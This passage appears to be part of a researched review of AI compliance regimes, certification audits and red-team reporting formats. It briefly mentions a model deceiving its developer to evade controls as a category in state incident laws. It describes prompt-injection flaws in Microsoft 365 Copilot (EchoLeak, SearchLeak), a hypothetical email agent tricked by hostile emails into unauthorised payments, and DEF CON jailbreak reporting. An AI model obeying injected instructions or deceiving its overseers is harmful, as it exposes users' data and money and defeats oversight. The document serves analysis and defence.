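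Some of the labels are doubtful too. The model labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, as measuring a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and the same number as measuring hallucination. The 1,852 harmful-use labels account for all of that heading's 12.35 percent average share, so the figure is probably an artefact. The zeros are more believable, and Prandi and colleagues reasonably argue that ordinary labelling errors would not overturn them. But the hand-labelled sample can hardly have contained questions on topics absent from the full collection, so it could not test whether the model would recognise those topics.

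Counting questions is also a poor way to measure testing effort. The email agent's 400 fixed tests would count as 400 questions, while the six-hour attack would count as one at most. Like a dashboard that counts events, a study that measures coverage this way will tend to undercount work on catastrophic risks, because much of that work consists of long tasks and expert attacks.

Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to compare what regulation requires with the evidence developers commonly disclose. They acknowledge that specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo carry out confidential evaluations, but argue that these fall outside standardised public reporting. This is a fair reason to exclude confidential evaluations, but developers also publish results on dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which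 compares eight developers, records published cyber and CBRN evaluations in which testers varied how much computing power a model could use. The 19 public benchmarks that Emmerson and colleagues later used for their Systemic Risk Index include tests of loss of control.

*Bench-2-CoP* is therefore good evidence that a company cannot show that it controls catastrophic risks by using popular general-purpose benchmarks, but it provides no evidence about what red teams test. Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators also ask for red-teaming results and monitoring data, which is sound advice despite the study's flaws.

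### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

NIST's Generative AI Profile includes CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) information and capabilities among its twelve risks, alongside confabulation (its word for hallucination), privacy and bias. An organisation that follows the profile therefore has to consider weapons risks as well as more common failures. But NIST limited the profile to risks with an existing evidence base and left out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That rule is defensible for practical guidance, though it favours failures that people have already seen.

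NIST's main framework has a similar history. In an early concept paper in 2021, NIST called for attention to the combined risk from "low probability, high consequence effects". Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, found that NIST's material still treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge than as a subject for detailed guidance. They wrote some themselves, including a scale for rating the size of an impact under Map 5.1, the item on likelihood and magnitude. They adapted the scale from an existing NIST publication and added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society.

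The need for checkable evidence affects even guidance meant to address catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues wanted each recommendation to be "measurable or at least documentable", so that an automated test or an auditor could verify it. When nobody could yet measure the probability or consequences of a risk, they aimed for a measurable process instead. This is better than leaving the risk out, but it means an organisation can satisfy the recommendation by showing that it considered a catastrophe, without showing that the catastrophe is unlikely.

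AIUC-1, which requires third-party tests for hallucinations but not for catastrophic misuse, has the clearest tilt of the frameworks considered so far.

### Rules written for catastrophe

Four newer regimes start from severe harm. They differ mainly in how much they specify about testing and who checks the result.

| Regime | Tests | Severity | Disclosure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
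| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Evaluations that match the capabilities of likely attackers, and outside evaluators with some exceptions | Four named risks that developers must always assess | A report to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary | Voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the underlying law for new models since 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | Assessments by methods the developer chooses | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Public summaries of results; incident reports within 15 days | In force since 1 January |
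| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Public summaries of results; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, with a yearly compliance audit | As in California | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits start in 2028 |

### The EU Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on how the Act applies to agents, developers who follow the code must look for risks arising from their own model's capabilities and must also assess the code's four main risks in every case. Loss of control is one of those four, so a developer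 cannot leave it out just because nobody has seen it happen.

The code is also unusually specific about attackers. Its third appendix requires testers to draw out a model's capabilities with the best available techniques, which must match what potential misusers could do. If a realistic attacker would spend six hours adapting their attack, 400 fixed prompts would not obviously meet this requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the rules on outside evaluators. They should have adequate access to the model, for example to its internal activity and to versions with the fewest safeguards. A developer does not need outside evaluators if it has already shown the model to be comparably safe, or if it cannot find suitable ones after reasonable efforts.

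The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that measures will often have to match at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is weak evidence that a model has no rare failures, so a developer could hardly use it to justify skipping better tests. CSET judges that the Code's safety and security chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

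The handling of the evidence afterwards is weaker. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the law lists risks that developers must assess but doesn't specify which evaluations provide meaningful evidence about them. The AI Office can ask for more information, but outsiders may see only a summary, or nothing. For companies that sign the code, the European Commission has said it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to it. Much therefore depends on how closely officials examine the tests, and the AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

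### Three state laws with one threshold

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first US law on the safety of frontier AI. The law, as reproduced in the AGORA database (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model does this by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

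New York and Illinois now use the same threshold. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives New York's figure as 100 people, but the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at more than fifty.

A threshold like this separates catastrophes from the scale used for other harms, so no number of insults or hallucinations can outweigh one. Espeland and Stevens would lead us to expect this from people who consider some harms incomparable. But the threshold also excludes damage that builds up slowly across smaller incidents. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would cost $2 billion without any single incident reaching $1 billion.

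All three laws require large developers to publish a framework that describes how they set risk thresholds, test models against them and respond to the results. When developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. The laws do not prescribe a testing method or specify whether a summary must include the number of attempts, the attacker's effort or the worst outcome. A summary consisting only of "we assessed biological risk and found it acceptable" might therefore comply.

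New York came closer to regulating the tests themselves. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original RAISE Act required a safety protocol detailing the developer's testing procedures. The final version, signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the protocol with a framework like California's. New York still asks developers to describe their approach "in detail", and a new state office can write further rules, so some of the lost detail could return.

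The incident-reporting rules leave out most red-team findings. A "critical safety incident" generally requires actual harm, such as a death that follows the theft of a model. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and even then the laws exclude deception that a test was designed to elicit. If a tester obtained usable weapons instructions, the developer would not have to file an incident report, though the result should affect its published assessment. This rule has a good reason, since developers might test less if they had to report every successful attack to the state. But it also keeps the near misses from which regulators could learn the most out of the official incident count.

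The states will then publish yearly reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the threshold is so high, a report could easily show few incidents or none, which would be good news but weak evidence that the risk is low. Laws written for catastrophes can therefore produce a count of zero that is as uninformative as the one on the dashboard in the email agent example.

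### The Illinois audit

California's law also provides few ways to check whether a developer follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois tries to fill this gap by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028.

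Illinois's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains several safeguards against lenient audits. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must have access to experts in frontier-model safety. The auditor can also see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk processes to demonstrating that they work as intended.

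However, the auditor's report under the act covers compliance and internal controls. Akerman, another law firm, notes that the act requires transparency but leaves the public and others to judge the models themselves. If one developer promises in its framework to run fresh adaptive attacks on its biological safeguards, and another promises only to run a fixed set of prompts, the auditor can check that each kept its promise, and both might pass. Even when the risk is catastrophic, the evidence is still about whether a company followed its own procedure, as Power would have predicted.

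### Who falls outside these rules

The catastrophe regimes apply to very few companies. The state laws' main duties cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10^26 computing operations. The chairs who drafted the EU chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The company with the email agent is almost certainly not one of them. It buys a model from a developer, connects it to a mailbox and a payment system, and perhaps seeks an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Concentrating on developers makes sense for weapons, where most of the danger comes from information the model can provide. It makes less sense when harm depends on what the model can access, because the company that connects it to a hospital or power grid decides what it can damage. That company mostly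 works with the voluntary frameworks, which let it decide how much attention to give to severity.

### Texts, tests or evidence?

Judging by their texts, not all compliance regimes favour common failures over catastrophic ones. AIUC-1 clearly does and NIST's profile does slightly, but ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't rank failures at all. The EU code and the three state laws start from catastrophic failures.

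The evidence on whether tests favour common failures is mixed. Popular benchmarks include little testing for catastrophic capabilities, but specialist red teams have spent a great deal of time on them. Some results suggest that developers put more effort into defending against severe harm. The UK AI Security Institute found most systems much easier to jailbreak for requests outside biology, and models in the MLCommons benchmark refused plain requests about weapons more reliably than requests for sexual content. The same may not be true of ordinary companies, which have less money for experts and fewer legal reasons to hire them.

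The case that compliance regimes favour common failures is strongest in what counts as proof of compliance. A developer can meet much of a law on catastrophic risk with a framework, a summary of its own assessments and, in Illinois, an audit of whether it followed the rules. None of these has to include a measured failure rate or an adaptive attack. The EU code sets stricter requirements for testing, but officials still have to decide how much is enough.

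Nuclear regulation suggests that compliance regimes don't have to favour common failures over catastrophic ones. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reports that US reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below one in 10,000 years. Engineers estimate that frequency from what they know about the parts and how they fail together, because core damage is too rare to measure by running a reactor. The paper proposes similar limits for AI, set by regulators, with an illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. Under the state laws, developers define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Regulators could change that, but AI engineers don't yet understand their systems well enough to calculate rare failure rates as nuclear engineers do. The preference for common failures therefore comes partly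 from the limits of the science, and better-written controls would remove only some of it.

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether compliance regimes favour common failures over catastrophic ones. A researcher could take several hundred red-team findings from company registers and ask experts to grade their severity without knowing how often each failure occurred. The researcher could then compare how long each finding stayed open, how much the company spent on it and what evidence an auditor accepted before it was closed. If severe, rare findings received less attention than common ones with the same expected harm, the regimes would favour common failures. Companies rarely publish such registers, and the Illinois audits, which could reveal some of this for the largest developers, are more than a year away.

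## What does a passed audit say about security?

Researchers lack access to company registers, so they have mostly studied the simpler question of whether organisations that meet a standard's controls are more secure. The best evidence comes from the older field of computer security, where people have debated this for decades. Several studies show that serious flaws can survive a passed audit, which is unsurprising because no audit finds everything. Few studies try to show whether an organisation has fewer flaws than it would have had without the audit, which is much harder.

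### Gaps under perfect compliance

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) read three US security standards line by line, looking for passages that could leave an organisation insecure even if it did exactly what the text required. The standards were the tax authority's rules for protecting taxpayers' data, the payment card industry's Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and part of the security rules for the electric grid. At least three researchers read each standard and kept only the passages they all agreed on.

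The final list had 148 issues, including outdated technology, vague deadlines and unclear divisions of responsibility. Four outside experts then assessed 49 of them. Two of the experts, a co-author of the grid rules and a member of the PCI standards council, had little reason to exaggerate the flaws in their own standards. The four experts confirmed 36 issues, meaning they had seen the problem in practice, often in their own organisations. They called another 10 plausible and rejected three.

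The 73 percent confirmation rate probably doesn't apply to the other 99 issues, because the researchers prioritized the riskiest issues when choosing which to send. All four experts had met auditors who used standards as line-by-line checklists, which supports reading the standards this literally, even though it may seem unfair.

Stevens and colleagues also cite the retailer Target, which auditors certified as PCI-compliant in September 2013, two months before a large data breach. But neither the breach nor the list of issues shows that the standards are useless. A standard with 148 issues could still prevent thousands of breaches, and the study did not compare organisations that followed the standards with those that didn't.

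Security staff seem well aware of the gaps. For *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in essential services such as healthcare and finance. Thirty-seven said their organisations had taken measures beyond what they thought compliance required, such as multi-factor authentication or searching their networks for intruders. Only 10 believed compliance programmes were enough for even baseline security. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and referrals, so the sample may overrepresent people who take security seriously.

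The survey also shows why it is hard to attribute a compliant company's good security record to the standard. If nearly every compliant company adds its own measures, those measures could explain the record just as well.

### Buying a certificate for a flawed shop

For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with 35 known flaws and ordered scans from six companies that certify merchants under PCI DSS. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside. The industry's rules require merchants to fix any flaw with a CVSS score of at least 4.0, along with some others, and this requirement covered 26 of the 29.

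After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the scanner required and then ordered another scan, until the shop passed. All six scanners eventually certified it with major flaws still in place.

| Scanner | Approved by the PCI council | Price per year | Flaws detected (of 29) | Flaws fixed before certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | $2,190 | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | Yes | $250 | 16 | 13 |
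| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | $2,995 and $495 | 17 | 10 |
| 6 | No | $236 | 16 | 9 |
| 3 | No | $804 | 7 | 3 |

This study is usually cited against certification, but it also contains some of the best evidence for it. The shop had to fix 21 of its 29 flaws before the strictest scanner certified it, and even the weakest scanner required three repairs. Any of these scans would leave a merchant safer than doing nothing. How much safer depends on the scanner, and price is a poor guide, since the $250 scanner left fewer flaws than the $2,995 one.

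The certificates did not reliably exclude the worst flaws. The shop had two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker send their own commands to a site's database. Both had a CVSS score of 9.8, and no scanner found either of them. Several scanners detected that the shop's database accepted connections from the internet, which should mean automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but certified the shop anyway. A reader could have learned about the open database from the scan report, but not from the certificate alone.

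Rahaman and colleagues then ran a gentler scan on 1,203 real online shops and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This suggests that the industry enforces its standard badly, but not how much the standard helps, because the researchers did not compare certified shops with uncertified ones. They also tested only remote scanning. Larger merchants need an on-site audit as well, which might catch more.

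### Do stricter requirements go with fewer flaws?

Common Criteria is an international scheme in which accredited laboratories evaluate security products such as smartcards. More than thirty countries recognise its certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of how such evaluations fail. Evaluations can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so buyers might reasonably expect certified products to be secure.

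In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) used software to match the records of 5,356 certificates with a US government database of known vulnerabilities. They found that some certification requirements were associated with fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. This is the broadest evidence available that the content of a certification scheme can matter.

This is still only a correlation, and a manufacturer that chooses demanding requirements may have been more careful to begin with. The number of known vulnerabilities also depends on how hard outsiders look for them. All the products in the study were certified, so it could not compare them with uncertified ones.

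Demanding requirements did not prevent serious flaws either. Janovsky and colleagues list several critical ones in products with high assurance levels, including ROCA, which let attackers recover private encryption keys. *SoK* describes a certified device for entering card PINs that researchers defeated with a small hole and a paperclip.

Vendors can also keep a certificate by changing what it covers. *Chain of trust* (2024), a study of how certified products depend on one another, found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing the scope of the certification instead of fixing the flaw and recertifying the product. The company with the email agent could similarly exclude the payment tool from its certificate. A customer would have to read the scope statement carefully to notice.

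### The 136 concerns about AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) applies the line-by-line method to AI. Five researchers read NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, a European self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They listed 136 concerns. One is that NIST's text refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so two developers could interpret the term differently. Four industry experts reviewed a subset of the list, and the researchers kept a concern only if at least three of the four agreed.

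The list seems useful, but the scores the researchers derived from it do not. The most prominent is the "Compliance-Security Gap Percentage":

(concerns rated high or extremely high) / (all concerns found) × 100

The paper reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23 percent of risks "unaddressed". But the denominator of that percentage contains only the gaps that the researchers found, so it excludes risks that the framework handles well.

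This can make a better framework look worse. Suppose a framework has 40 serious gaps and 60 minor ones, so it scores 40 percent. If its writers fixed all the minor gaps, its score would rise to 100 percent, because every remaining gap would be serious. A framework whose only gap was a serious one would also score 100 percent.

The reported figures don't match the paper's own counts either:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Percentage from these counts | Percentage reported |
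|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% in one place, 56% in another |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

These counts come from the paper's discussion of each framework. One of its tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI. The counts for the three frameworks are nearly equal, so there is little reason to believe the claim that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap. Each rating is a probability level multiplied by a severity level, a method with the problems that Cox identified in risk matrices.

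The paper illustrates each type of concern with real failures, but these don't show that following the frameworks harmed anyone. The failures listed under NIST include a 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem, which happened eight years before NIST released its framework. The paper also acknowledges that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were never meant to be strict security standards. It is right in its more modest conclusion that a company should not use these documents as its only security guide.

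### What 480 incidents can show

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) selected 480 incidents dated 2020 to 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They then used software to search the reports for keywords suggesting that a company had met particular provisions of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework or the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. A mention of a recall or shutdown, for example, counted towards NIST's provision on withdrawing systems.

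Of the incidents, 77.1 percent lacked evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires after a product's release, and 99.6 percent lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment, an internal document in which a company considers how its use of personal data could harm people.

A company may have followed a rule even if there is no public evidence that it did. A news article about a biased hiring tool is unlikely to mention an impact assessment, and the company may have done one without publishing it. Mumtaz and colleagues therefore use a separate category for insufficient evidence, which they apply to 92.2 percent of the 219 incidents covered by the GDPR. But they count the 77.1 percent without evidence of monitoring as non-compliant with the AI Act. The EU adopted that law in June 2024, so a company whose system failed in 2021 could not have broken it.

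Their most striking comparison is between incidents detected by a company's own monitoring and incidents found by outsiders. They rated 87.5 percent of the first group at least partially compliant with the AI Act's monitoring provision, compared with 5.3 percent of the second. They warn that only 24 incidents were detected internally, and that well-run companies may be more likely to have monitoring in the first place. A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection as one of the criteria for rating compliance with this provision. An incident that a company detected through monitoring is evidence of monitoring almost by definition, so much of the gap probably comes from the rating criteria.

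The researchers removed cases of malicious misuse from the study's sample, so the results reveal very little about resistance to attackers.

Even a complete record of incidents would not show whether compliance works. Suppose 900 of 1,000 companies comply with a standard, and 1 percent of them have an incident each year, compared with 5 percent of the other 100. The compliant companies would have nine incidents and the others would have five. About 64 percent of the incidents in a database would come from compliant companies, even though their risk was one-fifth as high. To compare the two groups' risk, a researcher would also need to know how many of the 986 companies without an incident were compliant.

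### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Stories about certified products that turned out to be vulnerable have the same problem, since one case can't show how often this happens. But one case is enough to show that a certified product can be vulnerable, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can search a user's email and files, is a particularly clear example. Bell (2025) announced its certificate on 25 March 2025 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*.

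Two months earlier, security researchers at Aim Labs had told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could email hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose private data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so the flaw was still open when the company announced the certificate. EchoLeak had a critical CVSS score of 9.3, though SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it.

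This doesn't mean the auditor made a mistake. According to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, the certificate covers how the company manages Copilot's risks. A good management system can have an open flaw, provided someone is responsible for it and working on a repair. EchoLeak may be an example of the system working, since Microsoft received a report and fixed the problem before any known attack. Outsiders can't easily judge how good the repair was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses EchoLeak as a case study and concludes that investigators would need more data, including change logs for Copilot's defences, to assess the patch and the residual risk.

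Copilot was recertified in March 2026, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* reports that the auditor recorded "zero non-conformities and zero improvement observations". In June, the security company Varonis disclosed another flaw, SearchLeak, which combined three bugs. According to The Next Web, one click on a genuine Microsoft link could have let an attacker steal a user's emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) notes that Microsoft has since patched it.

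The public dates don't show whether SearchLeak already existed during the March audit. But SearchLeak and EchoLeak both used prompt injection to extract a user's data, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to check for similar failures when they correct a nonconformity. A demanding auditor could have asked how Microsoft had searched for other routes to the same data after EchoLeak. "Zero non-conformities" means that the auditor found no departure from the standard's requirements, but a customer could easily take it to mean that the auditor had tried to attack Copilot and failed.

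The case of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects applications to AI models, is harder to interpret. When malware got into the tool in March 2026, its website advertised ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 report, which is an audit of a service provider's controls. Apostol, in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach*, traces the malware to a compromised piece of outside software. Neither credential guarantees that every outside component is safe. An anonymous post had also accused LiteLLM's compliance vendor, Delve, of faking reports, which put the quality of the credentials in dispute. TechInformed reports that Delve denied this and said independent auditors issue the final reports.

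In *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, published by the auditors' professional association ISACA, Singh (2026) argues that audits should shift from reviewing policies to stress-testing how AI systems behave.

### The case for compliance

In theory, compliance has four main benefits: it sets a minimum standard for security, makes companies pay for testing, gives each problem an owner, and forces someone to follow up. A company that cares about security might do all this anyway. The benefits should be largest for companies that would otherwise do very little, which are also the least likely to hire a red team.

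The evidence is strongest that a passed audit indicates a minimum level of security. The flawed shop could not get a certificate without some repairs, and the Common Criteria data suggest that certain requirements are associated with better products. But the minimum differed from scanner to scanner, and only a quarter of the professionals in the 2022 survey thought compliance was enough for baseline security.

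There is also decent evidence that compliance makes companies spend money. One organisation in the 2020 study had assigned 10 percent of its workforce solely to compliance, and regulators had fined an energy company $10 million for failing to comply. Some of the money pays for testing, since PCI DSS requires merchants to have a security scan every quarter. Even the $250 scanner found 16 of the shop's flaws, which is a good return for a small business. None of these studies measured how AI compliance spending is split between adversarial tests and paperwork.

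The claim about owners is plausible but has little direct support. Stevens and colleagues found unclear divisions of responsibility in all three of the standards they audited, so a standard can leave this problem unsolved. Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of accountability structures in 91.5 percent of the incidents they studied, but press reports rarely name the employee responsible for a risk.

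The evidence that audits lead to follow-up is mixed. The payment-card scanners made the researchers fix flaws and order another scan before they could pass. But earlier research cited in the 2020 study found that many organisations do their compliance work shortly before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. An annual audit is still better than none for a finding that everyone would otherwise forget, such as the email agent's unauthorised payments.

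None of these studies isolates what happens when a company translates a red-team finding into a control entry. The line-by-line audits examine the wording of standards, while the incident study and the Copilot case start from failures that became public. The payment-card experiment comes closest, because some scanners detected a serious flaw and still issued a certificate. But they did so because their rules for passing were lenient, and a merchant could still read about the flaw in the report.

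To isolate the effect of translation, researchers would need to give the same findings to two similar groups of companies, one receiving the full reports and the other only the compliance controls written from them. They could then compare what each group fixed and have new testers attack the repaired systems. If the groups did equally well, the lost detail would matter less than critics of compliance believe.

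## What should a report of a finding or a clean result contain?

Nobody has run that experiment, but companies have to decide now what their testers should write down. The losses described so far suggest five questions that a record should answer for someone who will never see the transcript:

- How bad was the worst outcome?
- How much effort and access did the attacker need?
- What happened when someone attacked the system again after the fix?
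- How uncertain are the numbers?
- What did nobody test?

Researchers have published a template for clean results, a form for reporting flaws, and a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. None of them covers all five questions, mostly because their designers had different kinds of evidence in mind.

### Kaur's template for clean results

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which testers would fill in once for each type of harm and each model. Suppose the company repairs the email agent, and five fresh campaigns then fail to obtain a payment. The main entries might look like this:

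| Field | Entry for the repaired agent |
|---|---|
| Type of harm | Unauthorised payments caused by hostile emails |
| Trial unit | One campaign of six hours, by a tester who starts from scratch |
| Trials and failures | 5 trials, 0 payments |
| Dependence between trials | Different testers, who shared no notes |
| Upper limit on the success rate | 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence |
| Result on a system known to be unsafe | 4 of 5 campaigns succeeded against the agent before its repair |
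| Result on an acceptable system | Not measured; assumed to be at most 10 percent |
| Claim the result supports | Campaigns of this kind succeed less than 45 percent of the time |

The trial unit matters most because the other numbers depend on it. If five campaigns each contained 80 emails, counting emails instead of campaigns would give 400 trials and a misleadingly low upper limit of 0.75 percent.

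Exact counts matter because a percentage doesn't show how many trials were run. After rounding, "0.0 percent" could mean no failures in 50 trials or two in 5,000.

Kaur wants an exact limit calculated from the actual counts, plus a second limit that allows for dependence between similar prompts. The reporting form uses m both for the number of responses collected per prompt and, in the correction formula, for the size of a group of related prompts. A tester who collected one response per prompt might therefore enter 1 and conclude that no correction was necessary, even if all the prompts came from 20 prompt templates. The form should have a separate field for each number.

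The last row of the table is probably the most useful to a compliance analyst, who can copy it into a register without overstating the result. Kaur has testers choose the strongest claim their sample supports from a fixed list. If a model passed all 520 AdvBench prompts, but the harm might occur only once in 10,000 requests, the developer could claim only that the rate was below one in 174. Kaur says the developer should publish that limit instead of saying that it observed no harmful outputs. Another field records whether a failure may be too rare for any affordable test to rule out. If so, the developer has to name the other evidence it relies on.

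Current disclosures fall well short of this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator. This was presumably Anthropic's figure for Claude 2, since the Claude 2 document was among the nine. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.

The template has no field for severity. It does record, as a ratio, how much worse it would be to release an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. That ratio should be much higher for weapons than for insults, but a reader would see only the ratio, without a description of what could go wrong.

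### From DEF CON to FLARE-AI

Templates for clean results are little help to someone who has found a failure. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial of written flaw reports at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and prepared 200 reports. A panel judged whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model's documentation.

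The panel rejected many reports because they showed a single example of a known type of failure. It then began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a wider pattern. Participants responded by mass-producing single-prompt jailbreaks, so after the first day the panel paid for jailbreaks only if they demonstrated a more general failure. One security engineer, initially frustrated, later won several of the larger payments. A company's standard for a complete finding therefore affects what its testers look for as well as what they write down.

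The event's software logged every prompt and response, so participants could not report only the attempts that worked. Automatic logging seems like an easy way to preserve the failed attempts that most finding formats leave out. According to McGregor and colleagues, the most valuable missing feature was a way for participants to label each output by hand, for example as safe or unsafe.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues for better reporting of AI flaws by outsiders. Some of the same researchers, with others, have since built FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form that draws on the paper's proposal and its broad definition of a flaw, which covers any behaviour or condition that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not anyone intended harm.

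*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems. The shortest form, OpenAI's on the Bugcrowd platform, had 7 fields, and the longest, from MITRE ATLAS, had 53. Most forms identified the model only by name, although developers said they also needed its version and whether the person had used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Without the version, an engineer cannot easily tell whether a report describes a new flaw or one the company has already fixed.

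The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted short forms, while people who receive them wanted more detail. Both preferences are reasonable, since a 53-field form may discourage someone from reporting a flaw, and a 7-field form may not give engineers enough detail to reproduce it.

As a compromise, FLARE-AI's form has about six required fields and up to 30 in total. The reporter first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone could use it maliciously, and the form then shows only the relevant questions. For the email agent's payment, it would show the questions about attackers. The reporter can download the completed report or send it to several developers and databases at once.

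In a sample report, someone has extracted part of a commercial model's internal parameters by sending it ordinary queries. The report lists the severity as "high" and the prevalence as "uncommon", and states that the attacker could query the model but not see its internals. This is more than most control entries contain, but the report gives no units for "high", no denominator for "uncommon" and no record of how many hours the attack took.

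Longpre and colleagues also separated severity for individuals from severity for society, after researchers pointed out that a problem such as flattery can look minor in one conversation but be serious across a population. However, the core fields cover only the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of impact and the time, so a minimal report could omit severity and the attacker's access. Requiring so little may be sensible when the reporters are volunteers, but a company can require more from testers it pays.

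### STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for how developers report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, how experts built and graded it, how hard testers tried to bring out the model's abilities, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. For each criterion, a reader gives the report one point, half a point or nothing.

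Several criteria would preserve information that an attack success rate leaves out. The guidance recommends reporting the maximum score as well as the average in most cases, because one dangerous answer can matter more than typical performance. Developers also have to give confidence intervals and state which safeguards were active. For full marks, they must also describe how hard testers tried to bypass those safeguards, for example in hours, and what results would have changed the conclusion.

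*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. None of the three reports included an example question, fully described how testers brought out the model's abilities, or stated which results would have changed the conclusion. The reports date from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

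They also found a case where a detail of the method changed the apparent result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers recommend a harder version, in which the model has to pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent. Someone who read only the original figures would have concluded that the newer model was no more capable.

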